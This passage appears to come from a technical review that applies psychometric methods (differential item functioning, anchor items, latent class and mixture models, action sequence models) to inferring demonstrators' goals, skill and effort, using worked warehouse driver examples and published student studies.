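With six biased tasks, the procedure keeps exactly those six as anchors, and in the next round they appear to have no DIF. A significance test can go wrong with fewer biased tasks, because with enough people it would also flag the apparent effect of −0.2 on the sound tasks in the first row. Halpin (2022), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, notes that purification stops controlling false alarms when about a quarter or more of the items are biased in the same direction. Chen and colleagues add that the result can depend on the starting set, and that later tests ignore the uncertainty in choosing the anchors.

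Regularisation estimates all the effects together but penalises large ones. The lasso, a common version, minimises

−log L + λ Σ|δ_j|

where L is the likelihood of the answers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some effects become exactly zero, and the corresponding items act as anchors. The results depend on λ, and the penalty also shrinks the effects that remain. It gives no valid p-values for individual items.

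Chen and colleagues avoid choosing λ. They first treat an arbitrary item as the anchor, which gives one of many scales that fit the data equally well. They then shift the second group's ability by the amount c that minimises the total size of the DIF effects,

Σ|δ_j − a_j c|

In one of their examples, all ten items have a discrimination of 1. Eight have no DIF and two have DIF effects of 1. The total is 2 if c = 0, 5 if c = 0.5 and 8 if c = 1, so the rule selects c = 0 and correctly identifies the eight items without DIF.

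When all discriminations are equal, the solution is the median of the effects, so it is correct whenever more than half the items are sound. In the five-item anchor example, the median effect is 0. When discriminations are unequal, the solution is a weighted median of the ratios δ_j/a_j. If the largest discrimination is twice the smallest, the solution is guaranteed to be correct when more than two thirds of the items are sound.

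The rule can work with fewer sound items if the DIF effects point in both directions. Chen and colleagues simulated 500 people answering 25 items, 14 of which had DIF, with six effects in one direction and eight in the other. They measured how often a method ranked a random DIF item as more suspicious than a random sound one. In a setting with small effects, their rule did so 94 percent of the time and the lasso 80 percent. A likelihood-ratio test did so 86 percent of the time with one genuine anchor item and 93 percent with ten.

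Halpin's method, robust scaling, treats items with differential item functioning (DIF) as outliers. Each item gives an estimate of the difference in ability between the groups, calculated as the difference between the item's intercepts in the two groups, divided by its discrimination. The method starts from a robust centre of these estimates, such as the median, then recalculates the centre, giving less weight to items whose estimates are far from it and none to those beyond a cut-off.

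In simulations with 16 items and 500 people per group, Halpin made some items harder for the second group by 0.5. Robust scaling kept false alarms at an acceptable level until about 7 of the 16 items were biased in this way. The Mantel–Haenszel test, the likelihood-ratio test and the lasso performed similarly when few items were biased, but got worse sooner as that number grew. But when only one item was biased, the likelihood-ratio test was usually better than robust scaling at finding it.

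Halpin also compared caregivers' answers to ten questions about young children's learning in Fiji and Vietnam. When intercepts and discriminations were tested together, a likelihood-ratio test with purification flagged all ten questions as working differently in the two countries, while robust scaling found three that worked the same way. Six of the ten had different intercepts, but the differences were not all in the same direction.

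*Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) uses the Gini index, an economic measure of inequality, to align the groups' scales. The index is high when a few items account for most of the differences between groups, just as it is high when a few people hold most of the income.

### When goals differ on most tasks

Most of these methods assume that unbiased items are common or that biases roughly balance. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable in educational testing, where developers look for a small number of bad questions to revise or remove. The assumption is much less safe for demonstrators, because the number of tasks on which groups diverge depends on how often their goals conflict. The biases also share a direction, since a group that wants safety moves away from the faster route on every task where that route is more dangerous.

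As before, drivers like P are 1.35 logits more skilled than drivers like Q. They score higher by that amount on each agreement task, but 3.04 logits lower on each diverging task. The table shows the results of applying the smallest-total-DIF rule to 40 tasks.

| Diverging tasks | Average difference across all tasks | Median difference, which the rule chooses | Tasks that appear to have DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
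| 10 | 0.25 | 1.35 | The 10 diverging tasks |
| 20 | −0.85 | Anything from −3.04 to 1.35 | Depends on the choice |
| 30 | −1.95 | −3.04 | The 10 agreement tasks |

With 30 diverging tasks, the rule produces the same error as anchoring on the diverging tasks. The other methods fail similarly. Robust scaling would start from the wrong median, and the Gini index would be 0.75 on the wrong scale and 0.25 on the right one.

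A disagreement between the average and a robust estimate can still be a sign that DIF is distorting the comparison of skill. Halpin (2024) proposes this check in *Differential test functioning via robust scaling*, comparing an estimate of the group difference that uses all the items with one that gives less weight to items with DIF. With 10 diverging tasks, the estimates would be 0.25 and 1.35. With 30, they would be −1.95 and −3.04, so they would still disagree, although both would be wrong.

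### Comparing pairs of tasks

Comparing tasks in pairs avoids the assumption that most tasks are sound. *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* (Bechger and Maris, 2014) defines differential item functioning (DIF) in terms of the relative difficulty of two items. An analyst estimates the difficulties separately in each group, then checks whether the distance between two items is the same in both. The difference between the groups' distances, divided by its standard error, is significant at the 5 percent level if it is above about 2 or below about −2.

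Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, show why this matters with an invented test for primary and secondary school pupils. The first item is 365 − 277, the second is (4 + 2 × 3) − 7, and the third involves adding fractions. The difference in difficulty between the second and third items is the same in both groups, but the first item's difficulty relative to those two differs by 1.5 logits between the groups.

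An analyst who assumes DIF items are a minority would use the second and third items as anchors. Subject experts might prefer the first, because it is the only one that both groups should find easy. The second also requires order-of-operations rules that confuse some younger pupils. The two choices fit the answers equally well, but with one hypothetical pass mark, half the secondary pupils pass under the analyst's choice and about 10 percent under the experts' choice.

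Items whose relative difficulties do not change between groups form a cluster. Bechger and colleagues studied a 15-item subtest of an intelligence test that 424 twelve-year-olds took on a computer and 572 took on paper. The items looked identical in both versions, yet about 22 percent of the pairwise comparisons were significant, and the items seemed to form three clusters.

In the warehouse, the contrasts would reveal a cluster of agreement tasks and a cluster of diverging tasks, 4.39 logits apart, whichever kind was more common. The contrasts do not show which cluster measures skill. To decide, the analyst can use the list of plausible goals to predict on which tasks speed and safety conflict. If those are exactly the tasks in one cluster, a difference in goals becomes a more credible explanation.

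This method needs a lot of data. Forty tasks make 780 pairs, so about 39 pairs would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if no task had DIF. Instead, an analyst can predict the clusters from the list of goals and test only that prediction. Bechger and colleagues warn against testing a grouping on the same data that suggested it.

### What a flagged task establishes

Flagging a task shows that people of equal measured skill respond to it differently, but doesn't explain why. Some flagged tasks have faulty wording or translations, and others require a second skill or familiarity with a particular setting. Wallin and Huang recommend reviewing the task's content and interviewing people about how they understood it.

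It can be unclear why a question works differently for different groups. Chen and colleagues compared personality questionnaire answers from 823 women and 609 men in the United Kingdom and flagged 11 of the 23 extraversion questions. Men were more likely than equally extraverted women to say that they nearly always have a "ready answer" when people talk to them, which fits earlier findings that men score higher on assertiveness. On another scale, men were more likely to say that they look before they leap. Previous research did not explain this difference, and Chen and colleagues could only conjecture that it reflected social and cultural influences.

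To narrow down the explanations for a flagged driving task, the supervisor could pay both couriers and porters for speed on it. If the porters then took the faster route as often as equally skilled couriers, their earlier choices probably reflected a different goal. If the gap remained, a handicap or a false belief would be more likely, as long as the payment outweighed the porters' own goals.

The explanation also determines what to do with the task. A test developer may remove an item with DIF, although Wallin and Huang note that this can leave part of the subject untested. A preference learner should exclude a diverging task when measuring skill but keep it as evidence about goals.

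## Scoring each demonstrator against several possible goals

The supervisor could compare couriers with porters because their former jobs were on record. Usually, though, nobody knows which drivers share a goal. An analyst with a list of plausible goals can still score each driver's choices against every goal and see which goal explains them best. Psychometricians call a group inferred from people's responses a latent class.

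### A separate answer key for each class

LaMar developed a model of this kind, the differentially scored diagnostic mixture model, for students who may misunderstand the goal of a task. Each latent class has its own answer key. Each student belongs to one class and has an ability within it, so a student can be very good at the wrong task.

The model starts with the probability that student j, as a member of class k, knows the response to item i that class k's key counts as correct:

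K_ijk = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ_jk − b_ik)))

This is the Rasch model, with an ability θ and a difficulty b that can both differ between classes. Students who know the response give it, and the others guess. The probability of response r is therefore

p(x_ij = r | class k) = K_ijk s_ik(r) + (1 − K_ijk) c_ir

where s_ik(r) is 1 if class k's key counts r as correct and 0 otherwise, and c_ir is the probability that someone who is guessing picks r. The analyst doesn't know the student's class, so the probability of all the student's responses is an average over the classes, weighted by each class's share of the population, π_k:

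p(X_j) = Σ_k π_k Π_i p(x_ij | class k)

Suppose a driver who wants safety knows which of two routes is safer 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random. The driver takes the safer route with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is P's success rate. Q's success rate of 0.7 corresponds to knowing the faster route 40 percent of the time.

Fitting the model gives each student a probability of belonging to each class. LaMar treats students as unclassifiable if their highest probability is below 0.85, a threshold that kept errors among the remaining students to about 2 percent in simulations.

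### Why the lowest ability means random choice

Without a floor on ability, someone who is very bad at one goal looks exactly like someone who is good at the opposite goal, so if two classes had opposite keys, no one could tell from the data which class a demonstrator belonged to.

LaMar prevents this with the guessing term. A person who knows nothing still succeeds at the guessing rate, which is one half when there are two equally attractive options. The lowest possible ability therefore means random choice, and someone who fails much more often than chance has to be scored with a different answer key.

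P took the more dangerous route on only 4 of the 40 tasks. With the guessing floor, the best fit for a danger-seeking P is random choice, and P's choices are about 2.5 million times more likely under the best fit for a safety-seeking P. This advantage comes entirely from assuming that people don't work against their own goals, which the constraint β ≥ 0 also imposes in the softmax model.

The guessing probabilities are the same for every class, so all the classes start from the same random behaviour. LaMar pictures each class as an arrow from this origin, with ability as the distance along it. This closely resembles the earlier choice model, in which the goal is the direction of a list of weights and skill is its length.

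Guessing is hard to tell apart from difficulty, however. If nearly everyone takes the correct route, the task may be easy, or that route may be the obvious guess. In one set of simulations, people preferred some responses when guessing, but the fitted model assumed that all responses were equally attractive. This wrong assumption increased the typical error in estimated difficulty by 0.80 logits on items with two options and by 0.05 logits on items with six. It raised the proportion of people assigned to the wrong class by only 1.4 percentage points, so it matters less for identifying goals than for measuring task difficulty.

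### The food-web study

LaMar applied the model to 3,455 middle-school students who had done the food-web task described earlier. The students watched an animation of grass, a kangaroo, a cricket, a lizard and a kookaburra, then drew arrows to show how matter moves between them. Of these students, 1,842 drew the correct web and 298 drew it with every arrow reversed.

Five organisms make ten pairs, and each pair is an item with three possible responses: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow. The correct key and the reversed key leave the same six pairs unconnected, so they agree on those and differ on the other four. A student who draws the reversed web matches the correct key on six of the ten pairs and the reversed key on all ten.

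| Class | Share of students | Mean ability within the class | Mean ability on a later ecology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct arrows | 76.8% | 4.30 | 0.52 |
| Reversed arrows | 18.6% | 3.01 | −0.43 |
| Unclassifiable | 4.5% | 0.80 | −0.66 |

The reversed class is twice as large as the group who drew the reversed web perfectly, because it includes students who made mistakes while following the reversed key. For example, the model assigned this class all 96 students who drew the second most common reversed pattern, and gave them lower ability estimates than those who drew the reversed web perfectly. Many of the unclassifiable students connected mostly the right organisms but pointed some arrows one way and some the other.

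The later test gives some independent evidence that the reversed key measures knowledge. In the reversed class, ability on the food web correlated at 0.25 with ecology knowledge on the test, compared with 0.29 in the correct class. Both correlations are low, which LaMar attributes to the test's wider range of topics. But if the reversed key were meaningless, students who followed it more accurately should not have done better on the test.

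The reversed class also scored about one logit lower than the correct class on the later test, so the classes differed in more than their convention for arrows. An analyst cannot directly compare the class means of 4.30 and 3.01, because each class has its own scale. The same problem arises when comparing P's skill at safety with Q's skill at speed.

LaMar had hoped to add two more classes for students who drew a food chain instead of a web. Each chain's key differed from the corresponding web's key on only one pair, which was too little to distinguish them reliably.

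### Marking P and Q against both goals

Applying this method to drivers is an inference from the work with students. In the simplest version, each driver has one success rate for all 40 tasks. The log-likelihood of a driver's choices under a goal is then

successes × log(rate) + mistakes × log(1 − rate)

where the rate is the driver's own proportion of successes under that goal.

| | Successes under safety | Log-likelihood | Successes under speed | Log-likelihood | Odds between the goals |
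|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 36 of 40 | −13.0 | 28 of 40 | −24.4 | About 90,000 to 1 for safety |
| Q | 24 of 40 | −26.9 | 28 of 40 | −24.4 | About 12 to 1 for speed |

For P, the safety key scores 11.4 units higher than the speed key, as in the earlier comparison of P's possible goals, while for Q the speed key scores 2.5 units higher. These figures use the success rate that best suits each goal. Averaging over all rates between 50 and 100 percent instead lowers the odds in favor of the safety key for P to roughly 60,000 to 1 and barely changes the odds for Q.

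The odds also depend on the assumption that the two goals are equally common, which gives Q a 92 percent chance of wanting speed. If nine in ten drivers in the warehouse want safety, Q's odds fall to 12 to 9, or a 57 percent chance of wanting speed, and Q can no longer be classified under LaMar's threshold. P's odds would still be about 10,000 to 1 even if nine in ten drivers wanted speed.

The analyst can use the same choices to estimate how common each goal is. If the analyst first assumes that the goals are equally common, the probability of wanting speed is almost zero for P and 92 percent for Q. The average, 46 percent, becomes the new estimate of the share of drivers who want speed. The analyst then recalculates each driver's probabilities with this share and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Two drivers are far too few for a useful estimate, but the calculation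 is the same for 400.

Q's choices reveal less about Q's goal than P's choices do about P's, because Q makes more mistakes. If the analyst knows a driver's success rate, only the diverging tasks provide evidence about the goal. Each of these tasks adds an average of 1.76 to the log odds in favour of the correct goal for a driver with a 90 percent success rate, and 0.34 for a driver with a 70 percent rate. The table shows how often the majority of a driver's choices on diverging tasks would point to the wrong goal.

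| Driver's success rate | 1 diverging task | 3 tasks | 5 tasks | 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 10% |

A driver with a 70 percent success rate would need about 25 diverging tasks to bring the risk below 2 percent. An analyst who discards unclassifiable drivers will therefore mostly discard less skilled ones. If those drivers tend to have different goals from the others, the remaining sample will misrepresent what the workforce wants.

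LaMar found a similar pattern in simulations with 300 students per dataset. The number of items on which the keys differed had the strongest effect on misclassification, and each additional differing item reduced the error by a roughly constant proportion. With 50 items, six response options and keys that differed on 90 percent of the items, the model misclassified 0.15 percent of students with two classes and 0.68 percent with four. The accuracy of the ability estimates depended mainly on the total number of items.

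Mixed goals cause a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose a driver cares equally about speed and safety and takes the faster route on 27 of the 30 agreement tasks and 5 of the 10 diverging tasks. The driver scores 32 out of 40 under both keys, so the model assigns a 50 percent chance to each goal however many such tasks the driver completes. The supervisor might conclude that the driver's goal is unknown, when the choices fit an even mixture of the two. The earlier model, which has a separate weight for each feature, can represent this mixture directly.

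### When both the groups and the anchors are unknown

LaMar's model needs an answer key for every class. Wallin, Chen and Moustaki (2023), in *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items*, developed a method that needs neither separate keys nor a list of groups. It looks for classes of people who find particular items unexpectedly easy or hard. The probability that person i in class k gives the response coded as 1 on item j is

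logit p = a_j θ_i + d_j + δ_jk

where δ_jk is zero for every item in a reference class. Each class has its own average ability and spread of ability.

Even if the analyst knew everyone's class, a shift in a class's average ability could still hide in its DIF effects. Wallin and colleagues resolve this with the lasso penalty, which assumes that most of the effects are zero. Their procedure has four steps:

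1. Fit the model with several strengths of penalty, estimating the classes and the DIF effects together.
2. For each strength, note which effects the penalty has set to zero.
3. Fit the model again without the penalty, keeping those effects at zero.
4. Choose the version with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters.

They tested the method on simulated answers to 25 or 50 items, of which 40 percent had DIF. The table shows the results for 1,000 people split evenly between two classes.

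| | 25 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| Items with DIF that the method found | 95% | Over 99% |
| Sound items that it wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% |
| People in the wrong class | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| People in the wrong class when the true parameters are known | 25.2% | 17.5% |

The method identified the items almost perfectly but put many people in the wrong class. Knowing the true parameters hardly helped, and neither did increasing the sample to 5,000 people, because each person still answered only 25 or 50 items. A company with thousands of drivers might therefore learn which tasks distinguish groups of drivers, but not what any particular driver wants.

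Wallin and colleagues also analysed 3,000 students' answers to 26 questions on a university mathematics test. The method put about 26 percent of the students in a second class, who found the last seven questions harder than equally able students in the first class did. On one of these questions, a student of average ability on the test's scale had a 79 percent chance of answering correctly in the first class and 38 percent in the second. The students in the second class probably ran out of time. An earlier study reached a similar conclusion using another version of the test, in which some of the same questions came earlier.

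This method is less suitable for finding different goals. It assumes that the gap between classes is the same at every level of ability, but the gap between drivers with opposed goals grows with skill. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) also lets an item's slope differ between classes. This could capture the growing gap, but it makes each class's unit of ability ambiguous as well as its average. The analyst must then rely even more on the assumption that most items are sound, which fails if goals conflict on most tasks.

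The class labels are also arbitrary, because swapping the labels of two classes, along with their parameters, leaves every prediction unchanged. Before calling one class "safety", the analyst has to check whether its members choose the safer route on tasks where speed and safety conflict.

### Choosing the number of classes

Adding a class never worsens the best fit, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. The BIC is

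−2 log L + (number of parameters) × log N

where L is the likelihood and N is the number of people. With 400 drivers, each extra parameter adds 6.0. A new goal needs three extra parameters if the difficulty of each task is the same for all goals: the share of drivers who have the goal, and the mean and spread of their skill. It must then raise the log-likelihood by at least 9 to be worth including. A class with its own difficulty for each of 40 tasks would have to raise it by about 126.

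Wallin and Huang used simulations with 1,000 people, 15 items and two true classes to test the effects of choosing the wrong number of classes. Five items had DIF in both intercept and slope.

| Classes in the fitted model | Mean BIC | People in the wrong class | DIF effects found | Sound intercepts wrongly flagged | Sound slopes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,673 | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
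| 2 | 33,600 | 31% | 100% | 4% | 6% |
| 3 | 33,624 | 31% | 100% | 8% | 12% |

Fitting too few classes hid the differential item functioning completely, while fitting one too many only produced more false alarms. On average, the Bayesian information criterion was best for the correct number of classes.

Real data may not contain distinct groups even when the BIC favours two classes. When Wallin and Huang analysed 4,967 people's answers to 14 personality questions, the BIC favoured a second class containing 11 percent of them. Ten questions showed DIF. The class was related to gender but did not closely match any recorded characteristic. Wallin and Huang treat the result as an illustration of their method, not as evidence that they found a meaningful group.

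Extra classes can also appear when the model assumes the wrong response curves. *Spurious Latent Classes in the Mixture Rasch Model* simulated answers from a single class, using items with different discriminations. A mixture of Rasch models, which assumes equal discriminations within each class, needed more than one class to fit these answers. *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (2026) extends the search for unknown groups to asymmetric response curves, which ordinary logistic models cannot represent.

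Differences in skill can also produce classes, as Frick, Strobl and Zeileis (2014) showed in simulations of Rasch mixtures. If all the drivers in a warehouse want speed, but half are experts and half are beginners, they might therefore appear to form two classes. In their review of DIF methods, Wallin and Huang prove that classes with identical response curves are equivalent to a single class with an unusual distribution of ability. They recommend comparing three models: one class, several classes that differ only in ability, and several classes that also respond differently to particular items. Only an advantage for the third model over the second suggests that something besides skill divides the classes.

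The identification constraint can also change the results. Choi (2014) compared three ways of putting classes on a common scale: using an anchor item, setting each class's mean ability to zero, and setting its mean item difficulty to zero. The number of classes found in the same real data depended on the combination of model and constraint. An analyst should therefore repeat the analysis with different constraints and starting values, and be wary of a class that appears in only some of the results.

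### A goal missing from the list

Leaving out a real class causes worse errors than adding a false one. LaMar simulated students from four classes answering 20 items with four options each, then fitted the model with all four answer keys and with only three. Some datasets also included students who guessed every answer.

| Answer keys in the model | Students who only guess | Students in the wrong class | Students the model considers classifiable | Typical error in ability |
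|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 | None | 7.3% | 83.0% | 0.60 |
| All 4 | About 10% | 17.2% | 76.4% | 0.61 |
| 3 of 4 | None | 25.7% | 79.8% | 1.28 |
| 3 of 4 | About 10% | 33.2% | 73.8% | 1.14 |

Students who guessed barely distorted the other estimates. But when a key was missing, the model assigned many members of the missing class to other classes with high confidence, and they looked like students of low ability there. This lowered the estimated average ability of the three remaining classes by 0.5 to 0.7 logits. The proportion of students counted as classifiable barely changed, so it was little help in detecting the mistake.

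The same thing can happen with drivers. Suppose a third driver, R, wants to save battery and chooses the right route for that goal 90 percent of the time. The faster route also uses less battery on 20 of the 30 agreement tasks and on all 10 diverging tasks. On average, R would take the faster route on 19 agreement tasks and 9 diverging tasks, or 28 in total. A supervisor who considers only speed and safety would find odds of 27 to 1 that R wants speed, and would estimate R's skill to be as mediocre as Q's. The evidence that R wants speed would be stronger than the evidence for Q, who does want speed.

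A low estimate of β may be a warning sign. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a robot arm that estimates β together with a person's goal. If no goal on the robot's list explains a demonstration well, the estimate of β should be low and the robot should assign roughly equal probabilities to all the listed goals. This would flag a driver whose goal had nothing to do with speed or safety, although a driver who chose at random would produce the same result. It would not flag R, whose estimated β of 0.85 is the same as Q's.

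Under the speed key, R makes 12 mistakes, and 9 of them fall on the 10 tasks where the faster route uses more battery. A driver who wanted speed and had a 70 percent success rate would make only about 3 mistakes on those tasks. Adding a key for battery use raises R's successes to 36 out of 40 and improves the log-likelihood by 11.4. To find this pattern, the supervisor must think to check battery use or notice that several drivers make the same mistakes.

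If nobody can list the goals, the analyst can try to estimate the answer keys from the choices. Consensus models from anthropology estimate a single key for everyone, but *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a later version that allows several keys. It also estimates how each respondent uses the rating scale, since some people give higher or more extreme ratings than others who hold the same opinion.

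Such a model relies on agreement between people. An answer key estimated from P's choices alone would copy them, including the four mistakes, and give P a perfect score. With many drivers like R, the model could in principle recover the 40 routes that save battery, but it would not predict the drivers' choice on a new task until somebody recognised what those routes had in common.

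## Separating skill from effort with sequences of actions

A driver who shares the supervisor's goal can still score badly because the work feels like too much trouble, and a final score cannot distinguish this reluctance from a lack of skill. LaMar points out that most educational tests cannot distinguish an able but unmotivated student from a less able but motivated one. A record of every step sometimes can, because skill and reluctance to make an effort influence different choices.

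### Which choices reveal effort

Suppose two drivers each face two kinds of choice. One is whether to fetch an extra parcel, which is worth 1 but takes effort that subtracts c from that value. The other is which of two routes to take, when both take the same effort but one is worth 1 more. Under the softmax rule, the logit is β(1 − c) for fetching the parcel and β for taking the better route.

| | β | c | Fetches the parcel | Takes the better route |
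|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled but reluctant driver | 2 | 0.75 | 62% | 88% |
| Less skilled but willing driver | 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 62% |

A supervisor who counted only parcels would see no difference between these drivers. An analyst who also observed their routes could estimate the first driver's β of 2 from the route choices, then find c by setting the parcel logit of 0.5 equal to 2(1 − c). An analyst who ignored effort and fitted a single β to equal numbers of route and parcel choices would estimate the first driver's skill at 1.1 instead of 2.

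Longer tasks offer more contrasts of this kind. In peg solitaire, a player can stop early or give up 1 unit of reward to reset the board. Suppose a player reaches a dead end with three pegs left, on a board that takes five moves to win, and will make no further mistakes. Stopping earns 3. Resetting and winning earns 5, minus 1 for the reset and a fixed amount for each of the five moves. The total is 3.75 if each move subtracts 0.05, so the player should try again, but only 0.25 if each move subtracts 0.75, so the player should stop.

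### Four simulated populations

LaMar simulated four populations that combined high or low skill with high or low motivation. Each had 200 players, who played 25 games on each of four boards. The median β was 1.65 in the high-skill populations and 0.61 in the low-skill ones. Each move subtracted 0.05 from the reward for motivated players and 0.75 for unmotivated players, while removing a peg added 1.

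| Population | Mean total score | Resets per data set | Typical error in mean log β | Typical error in the cost of a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, motivated | 3.77 | 85.7 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Skilled, unmotivated | 0.73 | 3.6 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Less skilled, motivated | 0.95 | 105.7 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Less skilled, unmotivated | −1.07 | 19.9 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

The two middle populations had similar scores, but the less skilled but motivated players reset the board about 30 times as often. The reset counts are totals for all 200 players in a data set, so 105.7 resets is only about one for every two players.

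For each data set, LaMar estimated the distribution of skill and the cost of a move together. The estimated costs never overlapped between motivated and unmotivated populations, and the estimates of average skill overlapped only slightly between skilled and less skilled populations. Together, the two estimates placed almost every data set in the right population, except for a few from the less skilled, unmotivated population that looked more like the skilled, unmotivated one.

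Some estimation runs failed. The true standard deviation of log β was 0.75, but the estimate was far larger for a handful of data sets from motivated populations. In one run it was 4.8, and the estimates of individual players' skill shrank towards zero. When LaMar repeated the estimation on one such data set, fewer than one run in five gave a value above 3, and those runs always had a much lower likelihood than the others. The search algorithm had probably stopped at a poor solution. Analysts can guard against this by starting the search from several points and keeping the result with the highest likelihood.

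The simulation could separate populations but not individuals, because everyone in a population had the same cost of moving. A reluctant player in a willing group would still look less skilled, like the driver whose estimated β fell from 2 to 1.1. In another simulation, where the rewards were known, LaMar estimated individual skill fairly well except at the top of the range. Players with a β above a threshold of 2.0 to 2.6, depending on the board, played perfectly at least 60 percent of the time, which made them hard to tell apart. The threshold was highest on the board with the longest solution.

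The success also depends on the simulated players following exactly the model that LaMar then fitted, and on all of them sharing the same values for winning and for a leftover peg, which the fitted model took as known. The model can detect players' dislike of making moves relative to the value they place on leftover pegs. But it would still assign half the β to players who cared half as much about everything, so their indifference would look like a lack of skill.

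### The Microbes game

LaMar also applied the model to real students playing Microbes, an online game about cell biology. Players buy parts for a microbe and then steer it through a tank. The parts include mitochondria, which help the microbe turn food into energy, and chloroplasts, which make food from sunlight. The study used the records of 238 middle-school students who completed at least one of six levels. Of these, 148 took a 24-question test on cell biology afterwards.

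The model treats each level as a separate decision process with 484 states, which record how many of each part the microbe has and whether the student has won. The student can buy a mitochondrion, buy a chloroplast, play the level, or stop. Winning is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. LaMar either fixed the penalties at 0.2 for losing and 0.1 for buying or estimated them for the students as a group. The effect of each part on the chance of winning came either from theory or from how often students won.

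For comparison, LaMar fitted two item response models that used only wins and losses. One counted only the first attempt at each level, and the other gave partial credit for winning on the second or third.

| Model | Costs of losing and buying | Correlation with the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, effects of parts from theory | Fixed | 0.507 |
| Actions, effects of parts from theory | Estimated from students who bought a part | 0.516 |
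| Actions, effects of parts from results | Fixed | 0.439 |
| Actions, effects of parts from results | Estimated from students who bought a part | 0.405 |
| Item response, partial credit | None | 0.379 |
| Item response, first attempt only | None | 0.317 |

All four action models predicted the test better than either item response model. By a standard approximation, the gap between 0.516 and 0.379 is about 2.7 standard errors. However, LaMar chose the reported version of the game data and the estimation method partly because they agreed better with the test, so the real advantage may be smaller.

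The table leaves out the models whose costs came from all the students, because their skill estimates were misleading. These models fitted the students' actions much better than the models with fixed costs, but the skill estimates from the two kinds of model were negatively correlated (−0.43 when the effects of parts came from theory and −0.14 when they came from results).

In the first of these pairs, the estimated penalty was only 0.006 for losing but 0.969 for buying a part, almost as much as a win was worth. Suppose a student has a 10 percent chance of winning each attempt without a new part and a 50 percent chance with one. If they keep playing until they win, they will lose an average of nine times without the part and once with it.

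| Costs | Value of playing without buying | Value of buying a part first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 − 9 × 0.2 = −0.8 | 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Estimated from all students | 1 − 9 × 0.006 = 0.946 | 1 − 0.969 − 0.006 = 0.025 |

The estimated costs fit better because they changed which actions counted as good, so a student who sensibly buys a part appears to be making a mistake.

The likely cause was a group of 50 students who never bought anything. Half of them made at least 17 attempts, so they had not given up. LaMar suggests that some may not have understood how to buy parts. With fixed costs, 46 of the 71 students with the lowest skill estimates in one model came from this group, so some of those estimates may reflect confusion about the game's controls rather than ignorance of biology. The later test gives some support for this. Under the model that best predicted the test, 12 students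 did poorly in the game but had test abilities above zero, and 8 of them had never bought a part.

When LaMar estimated the costs only from students who had bought something, the cost of buying fell to 0.203. The resulting skill estimates for the whole sample correlated at 0.99 with those from the corresponding fixed-cost model. The model that best fitted these students' actions was still the worst of the four action models at predicting the test. LaMar compares estimating such values from the students to adjusting a yardstick to fit the people it is meant to measure. An analyst who estimates rewards from demonstrators should therefore check whether the estimates change which actions count as best.

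### Timing as another source of evidence

Many logs also record when each action happened, but time alone is ambiguous. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) suggests that a long time with many actions points to active exploration, while a long time with few actions may mean disengagement or an interruption. In mathematics data from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026) estimated a correlation of −0.41 between ability and speed, so more able students tended to work more slowly.

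*A Continuous-Time Dynamic Choice Measurement Model for Problem-Solving Process Data* (Chen, 2019) gives each student separate parameters for competency and speed. Competency affects which action the student takes next, and speed affects when. One PISA task asks students to buy the cheapest ticket for four subway trips from a simulated machine, which requires checking the price of both a day ticket and four single tickets. One student checked only the day ticket and bought it after 33 seconds. The student would fail if judged by a final score alone, but took three useful steps before the mistake, which are recorded in the log.

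Chen's model scores each available action as 1 if it helps to solve the task and 0 if it does not. The probability that a student picks a helpful action depends on the sum of the student's competency and the task's easiness. If one of three actions is helpful, this probability is 79 percent when the sum is 2, 33 percent when it is 0, and 6 percent when it is −2. Unlike LaMar's model, Chen's therefore allows students to do worse than they would by choosing at random. A demonstrator who does this badly could be pursuing a different goal.

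*Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* measures effort by how people carry out their actions. In its shopping task, 400 older adults gave spoken directions through a supermarket. The model estimates how well each person chose their route, and measures their effort separately by how long they spoke, how much they said, how many turns of dialogue they needed and how long they paused.

To test this, the researchers simulated two groups that differed in both skill and effort but had matching average totals for speech, dialogue and pauses. A classifier using only the totals ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. A classifier using the model's estimates did so 99.6 percent of the time. The simulated data came from the same kind of model, so this result shows how well the steps can distinguish the groups when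 the model is correct. Effort here means how laborious the task was for people, which may differ from how much they minded it.

### Larger games and the limits of in-game reward

Xu and Ji tested their faster model, which gives everyone the same action values, on the four peg-solitaire boards from LaMar's work. The table compares the typical error in log β and the time taken by the main stage of estimation.

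| Board | Reachable positions | Error, older model | Error, newer model | Time, older model | Time, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cross | 22 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 35 s | 16 s |
| Big cross | 153 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 76 s | 17 s |
| Big L | 807 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 202 s | 19 s |
| Diamond | 5,923 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 371 s | 19 s |

An error of 0.10 means an estimate of β is typically off by about 10 percent, while an error of 0.40 means it is off by a factor of about 1.5. The newer model also handled a board with more than 23 million positions, with an error of 0.45. The older model would need to store about 1.8 billion action values for that board at each skill level tested.

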